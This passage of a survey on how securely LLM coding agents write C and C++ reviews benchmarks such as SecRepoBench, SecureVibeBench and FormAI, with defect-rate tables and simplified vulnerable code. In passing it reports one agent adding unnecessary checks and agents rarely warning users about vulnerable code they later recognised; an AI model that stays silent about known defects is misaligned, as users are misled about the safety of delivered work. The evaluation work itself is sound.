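All of this depends on sanitizers, but Mei and colleagues name only ASan, as an example of one that OSS-Fuzz uses, and do not report how many bugs each sanitizer caught. The crash types they mention include heap buffer overflows and uses of freed heap memory, which ASan reports. They also mention "use-of-uninitialized-value", which is MSan's wording, so some builds almost certainly use MSan. Each input presumably runs only under the sanitizer that first caught the bug, so a completion tested under ASan could read uninitialised memory without triggering a report.

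ARVO covers memory-safety bugs that crash on a stored input. It leaves out logic errors, and data races that need unusual timing. Signed overflow made up more than half of the reports on the models' contest programs, but in ARVO it would rarely count unless it led to a bad memory access.

### How SecRepoBench builds its tasks

*SECREPOBENCH* (Dilgren, Chiniya et al., 2025) turned ARVO's bugs into 318 tasks from 27 projects, covering 15 CWE types. It kept only fixes that changed a single function, and only functions that the developers' unit tests could check. Putting the old code back into the gap also had to make the program crash again, a check that should remove most of ARVO's mistaken fixes.

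The version of ARVO they used had about 5,000 bugs with a known fix, and only about 6% of them became tasks. Bugs whose fix touches several functions are missing, as are projects without usable tests.

The size of the gap matters, because a gap of the wrong shape gives the answer away. In this invented example, the fix added the `if` statement:

```c
int get_pixel(const struct image *im, int x, int y) {
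    int pos = y * im->width + x;
    if (pos < 0 || pos >= im->size)   /* added by the fix */
        return -1;
    return im->data[pos];
}
```

If only the `if` statement were missing, almost any sensible completion would be a bounds check. Dilgren and colleagues start with the smallest block of syntax that contains the fix, and if that block holds only the security check, they widen it to include neighbouring code. Here the gap would also include the last line, so a model could fill it with an array read without a bounds check.

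A comment above the gap describes the missing code. GPT-4o drafts the comment from what the vulnerable and fixed versions have in common, and a person then removes any security instructions and makes the wording less specific. For `get_pixel`, the comment could be "return the pixel at this position" but not "return the pixel, or −1 if the position is invalid", which would be an instruction to check the position.

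The remaining problem is that a model may have seen the function in training, since these projects are on GitHub. Dilgren and colleagues rename one local variable that appears both inside and outside the gap, such as `pos` to `offset`, so a model that reproduces the original code uses a name that no longer exists. They report that this works against verbatim recall, but it can't stop a model from remembering that a check belongs there and writing it with the new name. The fixed versions have been public for years, so some of the secure completions may come more from memorization than from careful coding.

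### How often passing completions crash

Dilgren and colleagues tested 29 models on their own and 15 combinations of a model with a coding agent, software that lets the model search the project and revise its answer. A model on its own gets only the context that a retrieval program selects.

The table gives the defect rate, 1 − (secure-pass@1 ÷ pass@1), for two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and o3, with and without the agents OpenHands and Aider. The scores for o3 alone and for both Aider rows are calculated from the gains that Dilgren and colleagues report.

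| Set-up | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Defect rate among passing completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 39.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-5 with Aider | 69.5% | 50.6% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | 79.6% | 51.3% | 35.6% |
| o3 alone | 47.5% | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| o3 with Aider | 60.7% | 43.4% | 28.5% |
| o3 with OpenHands | 76.4% | 53.5% | 30.0% |

OpenHands with o3 has the highest secure-pass@1 of all the set-ups. Of its 318 completions, 243 passed the unit tests, and 170 of those also ran the crash input without crashing. The other 73 would have reintroduced an old memory bug despite passing every unit test.

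GPT-5's results show why secure-pass@1 alone can mislead about safety. OpenHands raised it from 39.3% to 51.3%, but the defect rate among passing completions also rose, from 27% to 36%. Compared with Aider, OpenHands got 32 more completions through the unit tests (253 against 221), but only two more that also survived the crash input (163 against 161). A maintainer who merged every completion that passed the unit tests would have merged 90 crashing functions with OpenHands and 60 with Aider.

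With so few tasks, part of that difference could be chance. If the tasks are independent, the 95% intervals run from about 21% to 34% for GPT-5 alone and from about 30% to 42% with OpenHands. The agent also solves tasks that GPT-5 alone fails, and these are presumably harder. So on the tasks GPT-5 can solve alone, its code may be as safe with OpenHands as without it.

### Whether agents neglect security

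Across the 15 combinations, agents raised pass@1 by 18.3 points on average, but raised the share of completions that pass the security test by only 14.5 points. Dilgren and colleagues conclude that agents focus more on correct behaviour than on security.

The averages don't quite support this. The 14.5 points seem to include completions that survive the crash input but fail the unit tests, which nobody would merge. On average, the share of tasks with passing code rose by 18.3 points and secure-pass@1 rose by 13.7, so the share with passing but crashing code rose by 4.6 points. That is a quarter of the gain in passing code, and about the same proportion of GPT-5's passing code crashed without an agent. So agents mostly failed to make passing code safer, which is a weaker criticism than saying they made it worse.

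The combinations differ a lot. This table shows the changes, in percentage points, relative to the same model alone. The last column is the first minus the second.

| Model and agent | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Passing but crashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with OpenHands | +25.5 | +12.0 | +13.5 |
| o3 with OpenHands | +28.9 | +21.1 | +7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code | +22.3 | +19.2 | +3.1 |
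| Gemini 3 Pro with OpenHands | +21.4 | +20.1 | +1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Aider | +4.4 | +14.5 | −10.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Aider is the exception. Dilgren and colleagues read its working records and found that it had looked for some of the vulnerabilities, such as uninitialised memory and out-of-bounds reads. It may also have been too cautious, adding unnecessary checks and changes, and 21% of its completions did not compile. Gemini 3 Pro's gain in security was large partly because, on its own, it passed the security test far less often than models of similar strength.

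The newest models in the study included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all from the second half of 2025. Several stronger generations have followed, so the rates are more representative of models from that period than of current ones.

### The checks that models leave out

Dilgren and colleagues sorted the OpenHands with o3 completions that passed the unit tests but then crashed by type of fault. The most common fault was a missing check that the developers' fix contained, and the second most common was a check that the agent attempted but got wrong. Other faults included buffers of the wrong size, uninitialised memory and unsafe use of pointers. Dilgren and colleagues give no counts for these types, so it isn't clear how far missing checks outnumber the rest.

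Their example comes from the spell checker Hunspell. The developers' fix makes sure that an index is smaller than the length of a word before using it to read a letter. o3 left this check out when working alone, and again with OpenHands, even though the agent could look up how the rest of the code used the index. In simplified form, with an invented comparison, the two versions differ like this:

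```cpp
if (word[i] == '-')                      /* without the check */
if (i < word.size() && word[i] == '-')   /* with the check */
```

When `i` is far past the end of the word, the unchecked line reads a byte that belongs to something else. That byte is rarely a hyphen, so the program usually takes the correct branch and gives the correct answer. Unit tests for a spell checker also mostly use ordinary words, for which `i` is never too large.

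The code around the gap doesn't always show that a check is needed. In ARVO as a whole, about 54% of the fixes change a function that appears in the sanitizer's call stack, and only about 20% change the innermost function, where the bad access happens. A model can therefore write a reasonable-looking function whose result causes an overflow elsewhere. Agents can follow the callers, but o3 with OpenHands still struggled to keep track of the project's code. In 27 tasks (8.5%), its code did not compile, most often because it used variables, struct members or macros that don't exist.

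A completion can also avoid the crash but break the function. In the 2024 version of the ARVO paper, Mei and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repair 100 known vulnerabilities and tested the repairs only on the input that had caused each crash. GPT-3.5 stopped 13 of the crashes and GPT-4 stopped 20. One of GPT-3.5's apparent successes was in the network library nDPI, where the developers had fixed the bug by limiting how many bytes a call to `strncpy` could copy. GPT-3.5 instead changed an `if` statement, which prevented the crash but broke the code's normal behaviour, and a benchmark without unit tests would count the result as secure code.

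### How SeCodePLT and CWEval test C code

Two other benchmarks test function and security on the same C or C++ code, but they define a passing program differently. *SeCodePLT* (2024) builds its C and C++ tasks from large codebases. According to Dilgren and colleagues, these are also completion tasks in real projects, but they test function with mutated fuzzing inputs instead of unit tests.

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) wrote the 119 small, self-contained tasks in *CWEVAL* by hand. The tasks cover five languages, and 11 of them are specific to C and target memory errors. The prompts specify what the function should do without hinting at security. For out-of-bounds access, the test compiles the model's code with ASan and runs it on inputs chosen to expose the error.

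| | SecRepoBench | SeCodePLT (C and C++) | CWEval (C memory tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fill a gap in a real project | Complete code in a real project | Write a small function |
| Test of function | Developers' unit tests | Mutated fuzzing inputs | Expected outputs for given inputs |
| Test of security | Stored OSS-Fuzz crash input | Stored crash input | Inputs written for the weakness |
| Sanitizers | ASan, and very probably MSan | Probably those of OSS-Fuzz | ASan for out-of-bounds access |

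Dilgren and colleagues consider unit tests more realistic than mutated inputs. They are right when the goal is to measure hidden defects, because a maintainer would run unit tests before accepting a change. Mutated inputs probably reach more unusual cases, so testing with them may filter out some crashing completions before the security test begins. That would lower the defect rate among passing code without improving the model.

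For every CWEval task, Peng and colleagues wrote a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. This shows that a correct and secure answer exists and that the security test can distinguish the two solutions. The other designs provide this assurance only indirectly. SecRepoBench, for example, relies on the developers' code before and after the fix.

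The same formula works for CWEval, where "func@1" and "func-sec@1" correspond to pass@1 and secure-pass@1. GPT-4o scored 80.8% and 50.2%, which gives a defect rate of 38%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was 40%, and the worst of the nine general-purpose models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 50%. These figures look similar to SecRepoBench's, but they pool all five languages, and most of the tasks concern weaknesses other than memory errors, such as unsafe web redirects or SQL injection. CWEval has only 11 C-specific tasks, so even a separate score for C would be a rough guide.

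### Why the rate is both too high and too low

The 30% rate applies to places where a programmer has already made a serious mistake, not to everything a model writes in C. Most functions have no such pitfall, and a model that writes a simple getter or prints a help message has little chance of causing an overflow.

SecRepoBench's figures for error-prone functions can't be converted into a defect rate for a whole project, because nobody has measured how common such functions are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a project's functions are as error-prone as SecRepoBench's and that 30% of a model's passing versions of them are defective. If the rate for all other functions is 1%, the overall rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%.

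The same selection rules out a fair comparison with people. Every function is in the benchmark because its old human-written version crashed. A model that avoids the bug in 70% of its passing completions does better than the programmers did on these functions, but the benchmark leaves out all the functions that people wrote safely, and a model might write some of those unsafely. A fair comparison would need other programmers to fill the same gaps from the same descriptions.

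The security test misses bugs because it replays only one stored input, which checks for one old bug. A completion that checks the index correctly but frees a buffer too early will probably pass. The fuzzing that exposed hundreds of bugs in the rewritten PHP functions was a far broader search.

A stored input can even fail to trigger the bug it was saved to reproduce. OSS-Fuzz found each input by running the original code, and a model's version may take a different path on the same input. Mei and colleagues had this problem when they tried to put 177 old vulnerabilities back into a single version of Ghostscript. In 42 cases the original input no longer triggered the bug, and in 63 others a shallower bug crashed the program first. The surrounding code had changed more than it does in SecRepoBench, so the proportions don't carry over, but the results show that a crash input depends closely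 on the exact program.

Dilgren and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the old tests also work on new code, and they point out that OSS-Fuzz verifies fixes in the same way. But OSS-Fuzz checks whether a developer who has studied a crash has stopped it, while SecRepoBench evaluates code from a model that has never seen the crash and may have made a different mistake.

These two biases affect different claims, so they don't cancel out. The 30% figure is almost certainly much too high for ordinary C and C++ code. It is more likely too low for these 318 functions, since every completion that crashed had a real fault and some that didn't crash surely have faults too.

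Researchers could reduce the undercount with existing material. ARVO keeps 1,550 duplicate reports, in which different inputs led to the same fix, and Mei and colleagues recommend running all of them when checking a patch. ARVO's images can also rebuild a project after an edit, so researchers could run new fuzzing on each passing completion. The bias from choosing old bug sites is harder to remove. It also affects benchmarks such as *SecureVibeBench*, whose tasks span several files but still start from OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities.

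## Features implemented by coding agents in C and C++ repositories

Developers usually ask a coding agent for a feature and let it decide which files to edit. Two benchmarks test agents on larger tasks of this kind. In both, roughly half of the solutions that passed the functional tests still had the memory-safety bug the researchers tested for. A separate experiment suggests this happens partly because agents copy unsafe patterns from nearby code.

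### Returning to the change that introduced a bug

*SecureVibeBench* starts from the code change in which a programmer made the original mistake and gives the agent the same job. It has 105 memory-safety tasks from 41 C and C++ projects in ARVO and OSS-Fuzz. SecRepoBench instead removes the code around a fix, and the fix may have come years after the mistake.

To find that change, the researchers first use an algorithm called B-SZZ, which searches the project's version history for the commits that last touched the lines the fix changed. This is fast but unreliable, because the last commit to touch a line may only have changed its indentation. The researchers therefore also run the stored crash input on three versions of the project. The input must crash the version with the suspected commit, but not the version just before it or the fixed version.

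The history search produced candidates for 1,632 of 4,993 vulnerabilities, and the crash inputs confirmed 254. The researchers then dropped cases that lacked usable tests or that they considered too complex, which left 105.

GPT-4.1 turns the programmer's patch, commit message and related discussion into a requirement of about 200 words that doesn't mention security. The agent receives this requirement and the repository as it was before the patch. The programmers' patches averaged 42.5 lines across 1.9 files, in repositories that averaged about 2,800 files.

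Each solution gets one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | Behaves differently from the programmer's patch on at least one project test |
| Correct but vulnerable | Matches on every test, but crashes on the stored input |
| Correct but suspicious | Matches and survives the input, but Semgrep, a static analysis tool, reports a new problem |
| Correct and secure | Matches, survives and causes no new warning |

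In SecureVibeBench, sanitizers matter only for the crash test. The benchmark maps crash types to CWE numbers, including heap buffer overflows (reported by ASan), uninitialised values (MSan) and out-of-bounds array indices (UBSan).

### How many correct solutions were vulnerable

SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It produced functionally correct code for 49 of the 105 tasks, but 24 of those solutions were vulnerable or suspicious. The other 25 (23.8% of all tasks) were secure.

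The table groups these two outcomes as "flagged". The flagged percentages can be calculated from the other columns, and each average covers five models.

| Agent and model | Incorrect | Correct but flagged | Correct and secure | Flagged share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 49% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58.1% | About 28% | About 14% | About 67% |
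| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.1% | About 29% | About 14% | About 67% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | About 33% | About 9% | About 78% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.0% | About 30% | About 9% | About 77% |
| SWE-agent, average | 60.6% | 25.1% | 14.3% | 64% |
| OpenHands, average | 62.3% | 23.8% | 13.9% | 63% |

OpenHands had a correct-and-secure rate of 19.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both agents had a rate of 17.1% with GPT-5. Aider averaged only 6.7%, partly because it loaded too many files at once and exceeded the model's context window.

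Among commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code produced functionally correct code for 48.6% of the tasks and OpenAI's Codex for 46.7%, matching or slightly exceeding SWE-agent's best result. Codex, using GPT-5, wrote code that was both correct and secure for 19.0% of the tasks, so about 60% of its correct solutions were vulnerable or suspicious.

Every combination was run once, and the 95% interval for the best result is about 17% to 33%. A difference of a few points between agents is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

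The flagged share includes both confirmed crashes and static warnings, which are much weaker evidence. Across the main experiments, 4.9% of solutions were correct but suspicious. The researchers checked 120 of Semgrep's warnings by hand and judged 11.4% to be real vulnerabilities, 39.0% risky under some conditions and 49.6% harmless.

SecureVibeBench gives the 4.9% rate of merely suspicious solutions only as an overall figure, so the crash-confirmed share has to be estimated. SWE-agent and OpenHands together had 38.5% correct solutions, and 24.5% of all their solutions were correct but flagged. If 4.9% were merely suspicious, about 19.6% crashed, which is 51% of the correct ones. If Aider had no suspicious solutions, the suspicious rate for the other two agents would be 7.4%, and the crash-confirmed share would fall to 44%. The defect rate among these two agents' correct solutions is therefore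 probably between 44% and 51%, before counting static warnings.

That is higher than SecRepoBench's rate of about 30%. Both benchmarks use the sites of old bugs, which inflates the rate and rules out a fair comparison with people. But testing with a single crash input misses other bugs.

Some types of bug recurred more often than others. Heap buffer overflows account for 46.7% of the tasks, yet only about 10% of the solutions to those tasks were correct but vulnerable. The figure was 33% for the category that includes overflows of global arrays, but that category has only seven tasks.

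Agents also introduced risks through the way they chose to implement a feature. One task required writing output to a temporary directory. SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.1 first created the directory by passing a `mkdir` command to the system shell. Semgrep flagged this as a possible command injection, which ASan and UBSan would not detect.

### When the requirement contains the mistake

A requirement based on a faulty patch can pass the fault on to the agent. One task comes from rawspeed, a library that reads unprocessed camera images. The programmer's change limited a calculated value from below but only asserted that it was not too large. In simplified form:

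```cpp
value = std::max(value, lowest);
assert(value <= highest);
```

A crafted image could make the value too large, which aborted the program. The requirement was to raise values that were too low and to "ensure (with an assert)" that none were too high. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did exactly that, and SecureVibeBench counted the result as vulnerable. Aider with DeepSeek-V3.1 also lowered values that were too high, so the assertion could never fail.

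The second solution is clearly better, but the first followed its instructions, so counting it as a failure measures whether the agent improves on a bad request. The researchers give this requirement as an example that met their standards. It is unclear how many of the other 104 requirements have the same problem, but any that do would raise the defect rate.

A build without assertions would not be safe either. If the value is too large for the integer type that stores it, the conversion is undefined behaviour, which UBSan can report.

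### Six newer agents on the Last Secure Code Benchmark

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2026 on 450 tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages. In each task, the agent has to rewrite code that has been removed. The removed code is either the functions that the fix changed (155 lines on average), the whole files that contain them (1,782 lines), or a larger part of the source tree (4,120 lines).

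They also took more care with the instructions. An AI agent wrote each specification from the vulnerable code without seeing the fix. A second agent, which used the same model but could see the fix, then revised the specification, and human security experts revised it further until every statement was true of both the vulnerable and the fixed code. Under this rule, a specification for the rawspeed task could not have required the faulty assertion, because a fix that removed the assertion would also have to satisfy the specification.

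Hidden tests then check the agent's code. Each vulnerability has an average of about 11 functional tests and seven security tests, and the security tests attack the running program. Wu and colleagues kept a set of tests only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed code passed both.

Five of the models ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex. The C and C++ columns show the share of tasks with functional and secure code.

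| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Defect rate among passing solutions | C (69 tasks) | C++ (18 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% | 33% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 33% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 36% | 22% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 23% | 17% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% | 26% | 22% |
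| All six | 86.9% | 21.3% | 76% | 30% | 19% |

The best overall result, 25.1%, is weak evidence about C and C++ because most of the tasks use other languages and involve other weaknesses. Only 0.7% of attempts were functional and secure when the weakness was exposing private information, and only 2.4% when it was letting an outsider choose which addresses a server contacts. Sanitizers do not check for these faults, which break a policy that the specification never stated.

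Qwen3.8-Max did best in C, but it led Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by only two tasks. The model had also helped write the tests and specifications, and several of the paper's contributors work for Alibaba's Qwen team. Wu and colleagues see no sign that this gave it an advantage, since it ranked in the middle overall.

### Memory errors and the role of sanitizers

Wu and colleagues don't give functional pass rates for C and C++ separately, so the defect rate among passing solutions is unknown for those languages. The closest substitute is their memory-safety group, which contains 24 vulnerabilities, 21 of them in C or C++. The table combines results from all six models and the three task sizes.

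| Weakness | Vulnerabilities | Functional | Functional and secure | Defect rate among passing solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access outside a buffer, general (CWE-119) | 2 | 88.9% | 13.9% | 84% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 4 | 68.1% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 6 | 77.8% | 30.6% | 61% |
| Null pointer dereference (CWE-476) | 6 | 76.9% | 32.4% | 58% |
| Out-of-bounds write (CWE-787) | 3 | 85.2% | 44.4% | 48% |
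| Use after free (CWE-416) | 3 | 75.9% | 61.1% | 20% |
| **All memory safety** | **24** | **77.5%** | **34.3%** | **56%** |

Agents seem much better at avoiding uses of freed memory than other errors, but that comparison is based on three vulnerabilities. The overall rate of 56% is more reliable and is lower than for any other group of weaknesses in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the kind of defence required. A bounds check belongs next to the code that needs it, so a careful programmer writes it without being asked.

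A task from the image library libheif shows this well. The function has to follow a chain of references from one image to another until it finds an original image. In simplified form, a safe version looks like this:

```cpp
while (is_derived(id)) {
    auto refs = references_of(id);
    if (refs.empty()) break;
    id = refs[0];
}
```

Without the third line, the program reads the first element of an empty list when a file lists no references. Five of the six models guarded against this in some way. GPT-5.6 Sol did not, and its version resembled the original vulnerable code. It passed the functional tests but crashed with a segmentation fault on malformed images.

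That crash would have happened even without a sanitizer. Wu and colleagues write that their tests observe outcomes, protected data or "runtime checks", but they don't name any sanitizer. Some C tests may use one. In tests that don't, a stray read that lands in valid memory would go unnoticed unless it changed something the test observes, so the 56% could be too low.

Wu and colleagues' experts also read the records of 120 failed attempts, 20 per model. GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced memorized copies of the project's published code, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. The models had often memorized the version from before the fix, which made their results worse. The usual concern about training on public code is that a model may have memorized the fix and look safer than it is.

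Copying may also explain why code written for larger tasks was no less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's functional pass rate across all languages fell from 94.0% for single functions to 84.7% for parts of a source tree, but the share of its solutions that were both functional and secure rose from 20.0% to 30.7%. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a small gap is more likely to reproduce the original because of the surrounding code, while an agent building a whole module chooses its own checks. The pattern was weaker or absent for most of the other models.

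### What happens when nearby code is unsafe

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, directly tested the influence of surrounding code. They gave agents the same C or C++ task in two versions of a repository, one where similar code elsewhere was safe and one where it was unsafe.

The tasks come from CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities with crash inputs. In 804 cases the fix changed a single function, and in 253 of those the project contained similar code elsewhere. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and kept 20, from FFmpeg, Ghostscript, OpenSC, libxml2 and c-blosc2. As in SecRepoBench, the agent writes the missing code where the bug used to be.

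One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, a library for smart cards. The missing code adds a two-byte identifier to the end of a file path. This simplified version uses an invented structure:

```c
struct path { unsigned char value[16]; size_t len; };

if (p->len + 2 > sizeof p->value) return -1;
p->value[p->len] = id >> 8;
p->value[p->len + 1] = id & 0xff;
p->len += 2;
```

Another file in the project builds paths in much the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a length check when that file contained one. When the researchers removed the check from that file, GPT-5.6 Sol read the file and left the check out of its own code, which then crashed on the stored input.

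In this simplified structure, the extra bytes land in `len` when the path is already full, so UBSan would catch the bug but ASan would not.

Five models each attempted every version of every task five times, for 100 attempts per model in each setting. The share of solutions that compiled and did not crash on the crash input was 25 to 49 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe, averaging 35.4 points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

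This is strong evidence that the surrounding code caused the difference, because nothing else in the task changed. The researchers also confirmed that the original bug crashed both versions of the repository and that the original fix prevented the crash in both. But 100 attempts at 20 tasks provide much less information than attempts at 100 different tasks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

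The typical effect in real projects is probably smaller. Most projects mix safe and unsafe code, while Sun and colleagues made the similar passages they found either all safe or all unsafe. Fewer than a third of the single-function cases had similar code elsewhere. There was also no neutral version of the C and C++ repositories, so it is unclear how much of the 35 points comes from unsafe code doing harm and how much from safe code helping.

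In a second experiment, agents wrote web applications either alone or beside unrelated applications that were safe or unsafe. Compared with working alone, unsafe applications reduced the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. The effect was much smaller than in the first experiment, which makes sense because the agents had no need to read the other applications.

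The agents often had the information they needed to avoid the mistake. When Sun and colleagues asked three of them to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, they identified the bug in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately to explain the code, they attributed it in 76.5% of cases to following a similar passage that was itself vulnerable. They rarely gave an unprompted warning when they finished the task. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often, for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and three of the five models never did.

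The agent's explanation is consistent with the experiment, although an agent's account of its own reasons may not be accurate. Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the difference to between 39 and 55 points, as one would expect if they were copying.

### Whether newer models narrow the gap

The headline results suggest that agents have become much better at writing working code but no better at writing secure code. In SecureVibeBench, 46.7% of the best agent's solutions were correct and 23.8% were both correct and secure, using a model from September 2025. On Wu and colleagues' tasks in 2026, Claude Fable 5's corresponding rates were 91.1% and 25.1%. The gap between the two rates grew from 23 points to 66.

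That comparison isn't valid, because the benchmarks differ in almost everything that affects these rates.

| | SecureVibeBench | Wu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ tasks | 105 | 87 of 450 | 20, each in two versions |
| Agent's job | Implement a written requirement | Rewrite functions, files or part of a source tree | Fill one gap |
| Test of function | 434 project tests on average | 11 tests on average | The project compiles |
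| Test of security | One crash input, plus static analysis | Seven attack tests on average | One crash input |
| Newest models | Late 2025 | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |

The number of tests alone could produce much of the change. In SecureVibeBench, a solution has to match the programmer's patch on hundreds of tests, but on Wu and colleagues' tasks it has to pass about 11. Having fewer functional tests lets more faulty solutions pass, and additional security tests then find vulnerabilities in more of them. Both differences raise the defect rate among passing solutions, even for the same model.

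Comparisons within one benchmark avoid this problem, and the limited evidence from them suggests that newer models do better. In SecureVibeBench, SWE-agent's functional success rose only from 41.9% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 46.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the share of correct solutions that were vulnerable or suspicious fell from about 78% to 49%. With OpenAI's models, the average share of solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 6.0% for GPT-4.1 to 13.3% for GPT-5. However, these results come from single runs on 105 tasks, and all four models are now old.

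Wu and colleagues tested only one generation of models, so their results cannot show a trend across generations. They do rule out one explanation for the high defect rates, which is that a stronger model's passing code could look less secure than a weaker model's because the stronger model solves harder tasks. On the 271 tasks that all six models got functionally right, each model's share of secure solutions was almost the same as on all the tasks it passed. For Claude Fable 5, the share was 27.7% on the 271 tasks and 27.6% on all the tasks it passed.

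The newest models with any C and C++ results are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026. Sun and colleagues found that each dropped by at least 25 points when nearby code was unsafe, so recent progress has not removed that weakness. Their functional test is too weak to show whether the gap between working and secure code has narrowed. Running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a current model on the same C and C++ tasks would show this, but there seem to be no such published results.

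## Where static analysis and bounded model checking disagree with sanitizers

Several large studies of AI-generated C and C++ used static analysis or a bounded model checker instead of running the code on tests, and some report that more than half of the programs are vulnerable. On the one benchmark that applied these methods and sanitizers to the same programs, the methods mostly flagged different programs, and their results conflicted on whether models or people write worse code.

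### How a bounded model checker reaches a verdict

Many of these figures come from ESBMC, an open-source bounded model checker for C and C++. It looks for any input that makes a program break a rule within a limited number of steps. Take this invented fragment:

```c
int a[4];
int n = read_number();
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
```

ESBMC replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and turns the result into a logical formula. It then passes the formula to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make it true. `n` comes from outside the program, so the solver can assign it any integer.

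Tihanyi, Bisztray and colleagues (2024), in *How secure is AI-generated Code*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

BMC(k) = I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

Each state s consists of a position in the program and the values of all its variables. I(s₀) means the run starts in a permitted state, and each T means one program step leads from one state to the next. φ is the safety rule, so the last part is true if the run breaks the rule at some step up to k.

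In the fragment, the rule is that `i` must be less than 4 at every write. With four copies of the loop body, `i` only reaches 3, so no value of `n` makes the formula true and ESBMC reports success. A fifth copy adds the case where `i` is 4, which happens if `n` is 5 or more. The solver might return `n` = 5, and ESBMC then prints a counterexample, a step-by-step record of a run ending with the write to `a[4]`.

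The verdict also depends on which inputs are possible. If `read_number` never returns more than 4, the fragment is safe at any bound. But if that limit is stated only in a manual or a problem statement, ESBMC has no access to it, so the user has to add it as an assumption.

### FormAI and FormAI-v2

*The FormAI Dataset* (2023) contains 112,000 compilable C programs written by GPT-3.5-turbo. ESBMC flagged 51.24% of them. It ran with a loop bound of 1, so a program whose error appeared only on the second pass through a loop could count as safe.

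For the successor, FormAI-v2, Tihanyi and colleagues collected 331,000 programs from nine models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Pro 1.0. Each prompt asked for an example program on one of 200 topics, such as a QR code reader, in one of 100 styles, such as "excited". This time ESBMC kept raising the bound until it found a violation, covered every possible run or reached 500 seconds. These are its verdicts on the 310,531 programs that remained after the removal of near-duplicates:

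| ESBMC verdict | Share of programs |
|---|---|
| Violation found | 62.07% |
| No violation possible | 8.27% |
| Undecided after 500 seconds | 26.99% |
| Error in ESBMC | 2.67% |

Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that "at least" 62.07% of the programs are vulnerable, since the undecided ones may also contain violations. This lower bound would hold if every report were a real defect, but about two-thirds of the 765,366 reported violations are of two types that are doubtful evidence of vulnerability.

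Null pointer errors account for 38% of all violations. Many probably come from code that uses the result of `malloc` or `fopen` without checking it. This is a real mistake, but `malloc` almost never fails for a small request on an ordinary computer.

Another 28% are buffer overflows in `scanf`. Tihanyi and colleagues illustrate these with a GPT-4 program that adds two numbers. ESBMC reports an integer overflow in the addition and a buffer overflow in each of the two `scanf` calls. The integer overflow is real, because 2,147,483,647 plus 1 does not fit in an `int`. But a call such as `scanf("%d", &number1)` stores one integer, however many digits the user types, so it can't write past the end of the variable. Typing a number too large for an `int` does cause undefined behaviour, but not a buffer overflow. That can happen only with text formats such as `%s` used without a length limit.

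It isn't clear how many of the `scanf` reports concern integers, or how many programs would still be flagged without these two types, so the 62% is not a safe lower limit.

The ranking of the models is no more certain, because it depends on whether undecided programs are counted. GPT-4o-mini had the third-lowest share of programs with a violation (57%) but the highest share of undecided programs (37%). Among the programs that ESBMC decided, it reported violations in 93% of GPT-4o-mini's, the highest rate of the nine models.

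Tihanyi and colleagues also measured how ESBMC's settings affect its verdicts on a sample of 1,000 programs. With no fixed bound, more time led to more reports:

| Time limit per program | Violation found | No violation possible | Undecided or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 336 | 474 | 190 |
| 10 seconds | 430 | 500 | 70 |
| 100 seconds | 468 | 486 | 46 |
| 500 seconds | 519 | 416 | 65 |

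When ESBMC unrolled loops a fixed number of times, it flagged fewer programs as that number increased, because the longer formulas caused more timeouts. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it flagged 428 programs with one unrolling, 407 with two and 390 with three.

ESBMC cleared 42% of the programs in the supposedly random sample but only 8% of the full dataset, which raises a question about the main result. Chance can't produce such a gap, so something else probably differed between the two runs, such as the version of ESBMC or the mix of programs.

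### LLM-CSEC and static analysis

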